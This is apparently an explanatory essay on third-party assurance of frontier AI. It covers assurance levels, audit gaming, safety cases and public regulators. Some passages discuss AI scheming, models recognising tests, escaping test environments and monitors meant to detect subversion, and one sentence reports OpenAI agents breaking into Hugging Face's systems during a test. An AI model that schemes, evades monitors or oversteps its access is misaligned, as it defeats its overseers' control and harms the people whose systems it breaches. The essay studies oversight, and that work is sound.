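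At AAL-2, the assurer rechecks the developer's own test. Suppose the logs show that the developer ran it six times and published the best result, 99.1%, when the average was 97%. An AAL-2 assurer should catch this, though an AAL-1 assurer could easily miss it. The assurer also compares a statistical signature of the model it examined with that of the model in public use, and asks staff in several departments how they actually decided to release it. If all the evidence is consistent, the assurer can report that it reproduced the developer's result and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. It would probably still miss the company's worst test if the company had kept that test out of the logs.

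At AAL-3, the assurer looks for exceptions across the whole company. It continuously tracks what the developer's chips are doing, so a large system missing from the official list shows up as unexplained computing. The assurer would find the special version without filters and either count it or name it as an exception. Automated tests would keep sampling the block rate for years, and if an update lowered the rate to 94%, the certificate would no longer be valid.

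At AAL-4 the assurer assumes that the developer will cheat whenever it can. For example, the developer might recognise test requests and send them to a copy of the model with strong safeguards, while everyone else used a copy without them. The proposed defences include chips that sign cryptographic evidence of what they are running, unannounced inspections, rewards for employees who reveal hidden hardware, and destroying some chips to look for tampering. These measures are modelled on arms control, and Brundage and colleagues have in mind agreements between the United States and China. They would be excessive for checking a minor safeguard, such as a filter for insulting verse.

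The 1,000 requests could be the same at every level. A higher level gives readers more reason to think that the percentage describes what the company is really running, but it doesn't make the percentage more precise. Nor does it establish how well any test predicts behaviour in the world. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says this is very difficult to establish.

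### Eight principles and the failures behind them

The levels are one of eight design principles. Each makes most sense next to the kind of failure it should prevent.

| Principle | What it requires | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of risks | Cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence | The developer invites checks only on risks it handles well |
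| Whole organisation | Examine models, computing hardware and governance together | Selective scope, with a clean report on the best-behaved product |
| Levels of assurance | State the level and the untested assumptions | Readers take more comfort than the work supports |
| Access | See internal systems and records in a secure setting that the developer cannot watch | The assurer relies on the developer's summary, or the developer learns the test |
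| Continuous monitoring | Check fast-changing things more often, and let conclusions lapse | Stale certificates |
| Independent experts | Limit ties to the company, including financial ones, and require real expertise | Assurers go easy on a client or cannot follow the technology |
| Rigour | Let assurers choose their tests, fix the criteria in advance and record enough for others to repeat the work | The developer preselects the evidence, or someone redefines success after seeing the results |
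| Clarity | Report the scope, exclusions, reasoning and reservations | A clean summary hides what nobody examined |

Brundage and colleagues tested the first principle by comparing their four categories of risk with the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents. They found that the categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. This check is useful but limited, since they also judged which harms were significant enough to count. They deliberately left out slower changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

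The principle of rigour, more than any other, distinguishes this proposal from a checklist. The assurer decides what to measure, how hard to test the system and what result would count as failure, and writes this down before seeing any results. A developer could therefore no longer pass by handing over its best test. The assurer may widen the inquiry if it finds something unexpected. The developer can correct factual errors in the draft and record its objections, but it may not keep the test requests or train on them without permission. The assurer can also include distinctive test items that would later reveal whether a model had been trained on them. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the assurer should draw the unfavourable conclusion.

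The other large difference from ordinary certificates is how these would expire. Brundage and colleagues would review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor the public system's behaviour automatically. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on. For the 99% claim, these might be the model version, the filter settings and the products that use them. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would carry a warning or drop to a lower level until the assurer had reviewed the change. A developer could no longer test a strict filter, loosen it and keep advertising the original result.

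The weak point is detecting changes that developers should announce but don't. Brundage and colleagues report early techniques for detecting from outside that someone has altered a model's weights, but they say there has been little research on detecting new filters or standing instructions. Those are the changes most likely to affect a block rate, and a developer can make them in an afternoon. There is also no agreement on how big a change must be before the assurer has to test again. A strict rule would cancel certificates every week, while a lenient one would leave outdated certificates in force.

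A simpler option is to place assurers inside the company with at least the access that employees have. American authorities already do this at large banks and nuclear power stations. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), a group of experts will advise California's governor in November on whether to require it for developers of the most powerful systems. An embedded assurer could learn at a meeting that a filter had been loosened, but after two years of working alongside employees might be reluctant to report it.

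### When the grade becomes the target

An assurance level describes the check, not its result, so an assurer could in principle conclude at AAL-3 that a developer's safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues make this point but give mostly favourable examples, because they expect the assurer and the developer to fix problems together before anything is published. This is probably good for safety, but outsiders would lose one of the few signs that distinguish a rigorous check from an empty one, which is how often the assurer delivers bad news. To make up for that, the public summary would have to list the faults the developer repaired along the way, and the proposal doesn't clearly require this.

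Developers could also come to treat the levels as something to buy. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before they purchase AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence, and suggest that governments could specify a level. A developer that needs an AAL-2 report to win a contract will want it quickly and cheaply. Much of AAL-2 is easy to count, including the months spent, the departments interviewed and the internal tests repeated, so an assurer could supply all of that without examining anything closely.

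Credit ratings show how third-party assurance can fail. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the AI policy researcher Keller Scholl recalls how banks before the 2008 crash paid agencies to rate packages of loans. If an analyst thought a package did not deserve the top grade, AAA, the bank could take it to a more lenient agency, and the ratings stopped matching the risks. Scholl was criticizing a related plan for government-licensed verifiers, so his argument doesn't transfer exactly. But misgrading is harder to detect in AI assurance. AAA graded the loans, so everyone could see that the grade was wrong when borrowers defaulted, whereas if an assurer sells AAL-1 work as AAL-2 and no accident follows, nobody may ever find out.

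Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals of an audit fixed but let the methods change, so that developers have a less stable target to train for. Under their proposal, assurers would keep some tests private and combine standard evidence with professional judgment and open-ended attempts to break the system. Outside groups would publish measures of audit quality, such as whether two assurers reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, and an official "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an assurer's accreditation.

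The private tests and open-ended attacks are the most convincing of these, because a developer can't prepare for them by tidying its files. Agreement between assurers is weaker evidence than it seems, since two people with the same checklist will agree. A second assurer who repeated the audit with new requests would learn more, and the proposal allows for that. Professional judgment raises the same difficulty as it did in the American nursing homes. A developer that fails on one assurer's judgment will point to a competitor that passed and ask for more precise rules. Brundage and colleagues would send such disputes to arbitration, where the demand for precise rules may be just as strong.

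### Power's objection to examining controls

Much of the material these assurers read is part of the company's control of itself, so examining it is what Power calls "control of control". At AAL-1 they read organisation charts and the company's written statements about how it trained the model. At AAL-2 they also read release checklists, records of decisions and logs of who raised which concern.

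Brundage and colleagues reply that such records help the assurer decide how far to trust everything else. A test report is more useful to an assurer who knows who wrote it and what that person stood to gain. They share Power's concern, and warn that assurers easily end up auditing "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant". Assurers at AAL-2 and above must therefore rely mainly on direct evidence and use the company's documents as a guide to where to look.

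This is a good answer for the block rate, since the assurer sends the requests before reviewing the paperwork. It works less well for safety culture, where the assurer has no test comparable to sending 1,000 requests and must rely on interviews and records. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture, so this part of the plan is untested.

They also openly want organisations to change so that assurers can examine them, which is what Power complained about. Developers would build tamper-evident logs and accounts of their computing, and funders would pay for research on "auditability". Some of this would help developers even without an audit, because a company needs to know what its own chips are doing. But managers in the Scottish councils Cumming studied felt that they spent more time becoming auditable than doing their jobs, and AAL-3 would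 require much more of an AI company than Best Value audit required of them.

A more immediate problem is that nobody can yet deliver the levels that offer the best protection. Brundage and colleagues say that a determined liar could pass AAL-1 and quite possibly AAL-2. NPR reports that executives of six companies signed a document in September 2026 pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Three weeks of testing through an API would satisfy that wording. Its vagueness is a fair argument for having levels, since a reader can at least ask which one the company means.

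A developer can ignore even a perfect audit. Miranda Bogen, one of the researchers behind the interview study of AI assurance, raises this objection in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), saying that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools. Brundage and colleagues largely agree. They say safety requires adequate standards, reasons for companies to follow them and evidence that they do, and that auditing supplies only the evidence.

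### The proposal's authors

Some of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that would do the auditing. Two work for Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and, according to its *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, aims to serve as an external AI auditor. Brundage runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), he calls it a think tank and says it isn't trying to sign up large companies as customers. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he adds that it is not trying to be the auditors "exactly", though it plans some pilot audits. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company and Fathom, the nonprofit whose plan Scholl attacked, and people from both co-wrote the paper.

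This experience helps make the proposal good. Few people outside the trade would know that a developer's servers may swap models in the middle of a test. It also means that people who do assurance have looked at its failures and concluded that more and better assurance is needed, as Power predicted. Their recommendations don't all favour assurers. Some would limit assurers' financial ties to developers or let an official body strike assurers off. Others would bring assurers business, such as the purchasing rules, or protect them from lawsuits over audits carried out in good faith. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to that protection so that victims of a failure within an audit's scope still have someone to sue.

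## The case for safety cases in place of checklists

Brundage and colleagues would let assurers choose their own tests, but the assurers would still judge a developer against criteria fixed in advance. Some safety engineers think ritual compliance starts with such criteria. An inspector can confirm every item on a prescribed list without asking whether the items together make anything safe, and the inspected organisation soon learns to supply them. These engineers would instead require the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A reviewer then looks for flaws in the argument.

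A safety case requires a company to find the dangers and explain why its precautions are enough. With a checklist, the regulator has to foresee the dangers, and a company that satisfies every item can say it did what the regulator asked. Safety cases suit AI because developers know far more about their systems than regulators do and change them faster than anyone can revise a standard. The American nursing home's smoking goal would probably have done little to support an argument that the home was looking after the resident well.

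### A short case for the 99% claim

At the top of a safety case is the claim that its author wants others to accept. Below it are subclaims, which together should be enough to establish it, and each subclaim rests on evidence. The author also writes down the assumptions behind each step and the defeaters, which are specific reasons why the step might not hold. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards will block at least 99% of prohibited requests over the next three months. A very short case might look like this:

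| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test requests resemble those that users will send | A random sample of last year's prohibited requests | Future users will behave like last year's | People who get a refusal reword the request until something works |
| The safeguards block at least 99% of requests like these | 1,000 test requests, of which three got through | The software that marks the answers recognises a harmful one | It counts partial instructions as refusals |
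| Customers use the system that the developer tested | Matching statistical signatures and a record of filter settings | The record covers every customer | One large customer has a version without filters |
| The rate will hold for three months | Daily automated tests, and a rule for withdrawing the claim | The tests would pick up a fall | A new way round the filters spreads online, and the tests do not include it |

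The top claim needs all four subclaims, so a reviewer has to refute only one. The second rests on three recorded failures in 1,000, which would be few enough to rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. But if the marking software missed half the harmful answers, there were about six failures, too many to rule that out. The reviewer can check this by reading the answers.

The first subclaim is the easiest to challenge, because its evidence comes from the past and the most dangerous users will adapt. Suppose 5% of future requests come from people who keep rewording them, and 20% of those requests get through. If the rest get through 0.3% of the time, as in the test, the overall rate is about 1.3% (0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.3%). The top claim would then be false, even though all the evidence is genuine.

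The developer could respond by hiring people to attack the safeguards and adding their results to the case, or by showing that it cuts off users who keep trying. It could narrow the claim to people who ask only once. It could also admit the doubt and leave it to whoever decides on the release. A checklist would have included the problem only if its author had thought of it. A full safety case would also include an argument that letting 1% through is tolerable, which the 99% claim doesn't address.

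Safety cases can also become checklists. Once a regulator has accepted one developer's case, other developers have good reason to copy its subclaims, and a busy reviewer may check only that they are all there.

### What older industries found

Britain began to require safety cases for offshore platforms after the fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Railways have used them for many years. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) notes that an international standard also requires them for cars, and that makers of medical devices increasingly need them for certification. Lord Cullen led the Piper Alpha inquiry and later the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where he remarked that safety cases were meant as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves" (quoted in Human Factors 101, *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*).

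After decades of use, it is still unclear whether safety cases prevent accidents or justify their considerable cost. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety engineering, reject some objections, such as the belief that companies only ever write the case after finishing the design, but take others seriously, including the risk of bias. They also point out that people could ask the same questions about any safety activity. That is fair, but supporters still have to rely largely on plausibility and experience.

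### The Nimrod

The best-documented failure is the loss of the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod had a duct for very hot air running through a space where fuel could collect. The flaw dated from 1969, and modifications in 1979 and 1989 made it worse. The 1989 modification allowed the aircraft to refuel in flight. XV230 had just done so, and Haddon-Cave thought that fuel had most probably overflowed, run into the space and ignited on the duct. *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a summary by the safety consultancy Risktec, describes previous incidents that should have served as a "wake up call".

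BAE Systems, the company responsible for the Nimrod's design, drew up the aircraft's safety case with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, looked at it as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "open", with nobody having shown they were under control, and 30% "unclassified", without a risk rating. The fire hazard from the hot-air duct was among them. For many of these hazards, BAE Systems had written only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the task was complete and did not disclose how much remained. The project team accepted the work, as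 did QinetiQ, whose staff had not read BAE Systems' reports.

In a summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a paperwork and "tickbox" exercise. He concluded that a careful safety case would have caught the danger and prevented the accident.

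This failure counts against the view that prescribed lists cause ritual compliance. BAE Systems was not working from a list that omitted the duct, and its own engineers had identified the hazard. The safety case failed because everyone already believed its conclusion, and because the adviser responsible for questioning it did not do so. An AI developer that has released ten models without a disaster could easily assume in the same way that its next one is safe.

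Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but proposed making them shorter and calling them "risk cases". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes him insisting that they are about "managing risk, not assuming safety". In a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), he compared building one to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on one's attitude. He is probably right, but an assurer can't easily check the attitude of the people who build a safety case.

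### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) that the task of showing a system is safe leads people to look for evidence that it is, and to read ambiguous evidence in its favour. This is confirmation bias, and it affects honest people. Leveson would therefore have safety analysts try to show that a system is unsafe. An engineer who has to show that the 99% claim is true will run the test, see three failures in 1,000 and write up the result, while one who has to show that it is false will start rewording requests to find more failures.

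Hobbs goes further, citing research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. The bias may also spread to the reviewer. In the System Safety Mailing List's *NYTimes* thread (2014), the engineer Andrew Rae recounted Leveson's suggestion that regulators who read a case for safety adopt its authors' way of thinking when they should be adversaries. This is a particular problem for third parties because the developer decides where a safety case begins and what it discusses, whereas a checklist at least comes from someone else.

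Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, asked in reply why the engineers who approve aircraft parts on the American regulator's behalf don't suffer badly from the same bias. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes have since weakened the premise of his 2014 question, although pressure from managers may explain more of that failure than bias does. A contributor to another discussion on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that present the same evidence for the same equipment under both safety-case rules and civil aviation's rules. He saw no systematic difference in how assessors approached the two. Nobody in these exchanges had measured the bias, so the disagreement rests on experienced people's observations.

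### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a problem and try to counter it by including opposing arguments in the safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out their method, which requires the author to search for defeaters and record each one with its response. For example, the author can write a counterclaim ("the marking software misses half the harmful answers") and see how much evidence supports it, or build a countercase, a complete argument that the system is not safe.

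The method also restricts what counts as an argument. Authors build the case from five kinds of building block, and for each step they must explain why the subclaims are enough to establish the claim above them. Ideally the step is deductive, so that anyone who accepts the subclaims has to accept the claim. For each piece of evidence, they ask how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A policy document that promises a 99% block rate is weak evidence, because a developer with ineffective safeguards could have written the same document. The case is finished when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

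Assurance 2.0 can put numbers on confidence, but their use is limited. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the four subclaims in the table, the doubts could add up and leave only 80% confidence in the top claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applied the method to AI, notes that Bloomfield and Rushby give little weight to the absolute figures for higher-level claims and recommend using them only for comparison.

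Searching for defeaters is a good answer to Leveson if the searcher wants to refute the safety case, but a weaker one if the authors search for their own mistakes, because they also decide when a defeater has been answered adequately. BAE Systems had recorded the hazard that destroyed XV230, and a register of defeaters doesn't help if people treat an open entry as a formality.

### From proposal to published cases

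*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Much of the work that followed consisted of sketches, which are arguments about imagined systems, and some of these came from researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute. Outsiders could criticise a sketch, but no release depended on their accepting it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan draw on safety engineering and law and aim to rethink the foundations of safety cases.

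In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both a top human's skill at acting unnoticed and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

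Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months using Assurance 2.0 to look for flaws in DeepMind's scheming inability safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praise DeepMind for arguing so openly, but they found problems in its top claim. The claim did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. It also covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant a research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case in deciding to release the model or had written it only as research.

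The reviewers also disputed that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Nobody had hidden anything, and ordinary oversight failed both times. These examples damage DeepMind's argument, because it had offered little evidence that human oversight prevents severe harm. But Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, and both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument concerned a model that intends to do damage and has to avoid getting caught.

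The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to narrow claims about the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to claims about the model in real use. A checklist could have recorded that DeepMind had run its tests, published the results and left "severe harm" undefined, but it would probably not have led anyone to CrowdStrike. Still, the review is a limited test of the method. Bloomfield helped to invent Assurance 2.0, and no team was given the same amount of time to work without it. Some findings also concern form, such as the case's failure to use the preferred notation for arguments, and a future developer could fix those without making its system safer.

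Barrett and colleagues had no power to reject the case. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but their review came out about a year after Google released the model. They write that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found early, and asked for the missing analysis before doing any more work. Reviewers can do this only if the developer has agreed to wait for them.

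Anthropic publishes similar arguments as Risk Reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two sections of the August 2026 report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review, but it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. A second team, which had much more non-public data, agreed in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR could therefore dissent in public, which gives a reviewer some influence because the developer has to explain itself to anyone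 who reads both documents. However, neither review decided whether Anthropic could use its models.

### OpenAI's cases for training

In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

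In a safety case under these guidelines, the developer would make three main arguments: that training does not reward bad behaviour, that the model could not get out of its test environment if it tried, and that monitors would notice an attempt. If staff do not respond to a high-priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines do not cover how a company uses or sells the finished model.

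*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI challenges the safety case for a training run. Another member of the team looks for weaknesses in the case and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the people running the training have to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every run that relies on it.

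This process is much better than what happened with the Nimrod. A named person has the job of disagreeing, and an open hazard would at least need a written answer. But the dissenter is a colleague of the people whose work he criticises, and everyone with a veto is an executive of a company that wants the model. OpenAI could make the process more credible by publishing how many dissent reports recommended a pause and how often a leader used the veto. If both numbers were still zero after fifty runs, readers might reasonably suspect that the process was a ritual.

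By November, the guidelines had become practice, by OpenAI's account. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI also says that it has paused training and held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is evidence that someone inside the company can block a model, although a company can do that without writing a safety case.

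Outsiders now see part of the safety argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November with four assessors, whose work it describes as "complementing our safety cases". One of them, Transluce, will receive safety-case documentation during a six-week study of the company's alignment tests. Another, Apollo Research, will examine four claims that would fit readily into a safety case: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it inside the company, and monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI may redact confidential details, but it may not redact a conclusion merely because it is unwelcome.

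The announced terms don't give assessors a veto over training runs or releases. Mowshowitz also complains that no assessor will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, so the public may never learn whether the dissent reports are any good.

On 30 November OpenAI made the more ambitious proposal that developers across the industry should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Someone would then have to decide when a demonstration was not good enough, and a developer's own executives would be a poor choice.

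## The case for public authority over assurance, and what the laws provide

Supporters of letting a public body decide argue that private assurance becomes a ritual when nobody with legal power acts on its findings. METR and the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could publish their doubts, but they couldn't delay a release or fine anyone. If an adverse finding (an assurer's conclusion that a claim is wrong or that a developer has broken a rule) has no consequences, the developer can carry on as before, and the assurer has little reason to look for more faults. A public authority can demand documents, fine a company, keep its product off the market, and punish an assurer for careless work.

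But heavy consequences can discourage honest checks. The American nursing-home inspectors responded weakly because they feared another fight with a lawyer. An AI assurer may be tempted to describe a fault as an opportunity for improvement if an adverse finding would stop a major launch. This is less likely if the authority can also impose small penalties for minor faults.

Supporters of public authority disagree about how much of the work the state should do itself.

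### Public testers

In the most direct form of public authority, government employees test the most dangerous systems. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine auditing regimes, most of them American. These included the regimes for aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts and the computer security of nuclear power plants. They divided an audit into three steps (developing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence) and looked at whether public bodies or private firms carried out each one.

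Public bodies did more of the work in industries where a failure could badly harm outsiders, where people understood the risks poorly, where checking compliance was expensive, and where audits involved sensitive information. They also did more in industries with only a few large companies. In aviation, they were heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and the public body judged only the auditors.

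Stein and colleagues think advanced AI is closer to aviation. They recommend that public bodies participate directly in the most safety-critical tests of models, especially grey-box and white-box tests, in which the tester can see some or all of a model's internal workings. Private firms under public oversight could audit governance and computer security and run black-box tests, which use only the model's inputs and outputs.

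A private assurer could send the 1,000 test requests used to check the claim that safeguards block at least 99% of prohibited requests in most categories. But when the requests are for help making a nerve agent, the tester has to know which answers would work, and a government's weapons scientists can judge that without spreading the knowledge to a private firm. Public testers would also be better placed to study the model's internal workings for signs that it recognises a test, because developers may be unwilling to give a commercial assurer that much access.

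The study describes who carries out audits but doesn't assess how well they work. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this, and assume that a regime tends to be effective when its auditors suit the conditions in the industry. Their aviation case shows why that assumption is risky. The American regulator was responsible for every step, yet by the time of the 737 MAX it was letting Boeing certify most of its own work. A public body that runs short of engineers may keep its legal responsibility but hand the work back to the company.

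An AI regulator could easily run short of qualified staff too. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees for AI auditing, as it does for nuclear safety and the life sciences. Most people who can do this work could earn more at the companies they would be testing. Stein and colleagues suggest paying for the public body with a mixture of taxes and industry fees, and letting its staff build expertise by doing audits. They also suggest a pool of private audit firms that would be assigned work according to their expertise. If the public body assigned the work, it could use private experts without letting developers pick them.

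Public testers also need a right of access. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, but only by agreement with developers, who could withdraw. Stein and colleagues want regulators to guarantee access and developers to commit in advance to specific actions if an audit produces specific results. Suppose a developer has promised to postpone a release if the measured block rate is below 97%. If testers find 95%, nobody has to argue about whether that is good enough while under pressure to release.

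### A board to oversee private assurers

A government with few testers of its own could concentrate on supervising private ones. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) propose a permanent board to develop and keep revising AI auditing methods. They think writing fixed standards is harmful because the standards multiply, contradict one another and soon go out of date.

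ChatGPT is one of their examples. In less than a year, OpenAI replaced the model underneath it, gave it the ability to interpret images, and connected it to an image generator. An audit standard written for the original product would not have covered most of these changes. Outside programmers can also change the risk. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT combined several copies of a language model so that they could pursue a plan in steps, a use that no internal audit of the model had tested. A model can become more dangerous without being changed if someone releases better software for designing biological agents and the model can help people use it.

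The board would promote audits of a company's development process and safety culture as well as its finished model. Manheim and colleagues point out that aviation, nuclear power, medicines and accounting all have independent bodies that set standards. But the bodies they mention have different powers. America's Financial Accounting Standards Board writes accounting rules and cannot punish a company for breaking them, while the Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market. If an AI board could only publish good methods, assurers would be free to use worse ones. Manheim and colleagues also use the drug industry to warn about capture, in which companies gain control of the people who write and enforce the rules.

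The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a closer model for disciplining assurers. Until the early 2000s, American accounting firms mostly reviewed one another's work. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the PCAOB through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It is formally a private nonprofit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal regulator, appoints its members and approves its rules. Firms that audit public companies must register with it. The board sets auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year and others at least every three years, and can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies.

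There is some evidence that inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, change how auditors behave. Several foreign governments refused to let the board inspect accounting firms on their territory, even firms that audited companies listed in the United States. In a 2016 study, the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign auditors the board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported weaknesses in a client's controls. They may have looked harder, but they may also have issued more warnings to protect themselves.

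Accountants have also cheated the board. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, $50 million for misconduct that included obtaining confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of the information came from a PCAOB employee who wanted a job at KPMG. Staff at the firm then went back over the paperwork for those audits to prepare for inspection, much as nursing homes had brought in flowers and pets.

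An AI board could make this kind of preparation less useful. Its inspectors could send new requests to a stored copy of the system an assurer examined and see whether they get a similar block rate, whereas inspectors of company audits cannot go back and count the goods that were in a warehouse last December. The law would have to require developers to keep a copy of each system that an assurer examines, with its filters and settings unchanged. The board would then be gathering new evidence, which largely answers the objection that it only adds another layer of people reading one another's forms.

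### Licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, would leave even more of the work to private firms. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments decide what outcomes they want, license private regulators, and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from one of them. The private regulators would compete to find the best methods. Governments would check whether each regulator's clients achieved the outcomes, and could revoke its licence if they did not.

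This should mean the government needs fewer experts. It should also make regulation faster, because a private regulator could change its tests without waiting for new legislation. In principle, it also avoids ritual compliance, because one couldn't satisfy the government with good paperwork while its clients' products kept hurting people.

Judging a private regulator by outcomes works best for harms that happen often enough to count, such as fraud or prohibited requests that get past safeguards, and works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a regulator has three clients, and each has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, which almost everyone would consider intolerable. The regulator would still have about a 46% chance of a perfect record after five years (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46). To show with 95% confidence that the annual risk per client was no more than 5%, the government would need 59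 client-years without a catastrophe, which would take three clients almost 20 years. Until then, it would have to judge the regulator by its methods or by a substitute such as the block rate, which developers can learn to improve without making their systems safer.

Competition could also make the regulators lenient, as it did with the agencies that rated packages of loans before 2008. Officials would have to notice when this happened, and for that they would need much of the expertise that the plan was supposed to let them do without.

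The American nonprofit Fathom promotes a similar idea, which it calls independent verification organisations (IVOs). California's SB 813 is the best-known attempt to put it into law, and California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. The original bill would have let approved private bodies certify AI systems. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026) describes a legal presumption that might have protected developers from liability in lawsuits over certified systems.

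Supporters of shielding certified developers from lawsuits argue that a voluntary scheme must offer developers something, and that this protection is worth more to them than a badge. But an injured person who sues has a strong motive to find out what went wrong, and a court can order the company to hand over its records. A certificate that blocked the lawsuit would remove this check and leave the victim to bear the losses from the verifier's mistakes. Developers would also want the cheapest certificate, since a careless audit would protect them as well as a thorough one.

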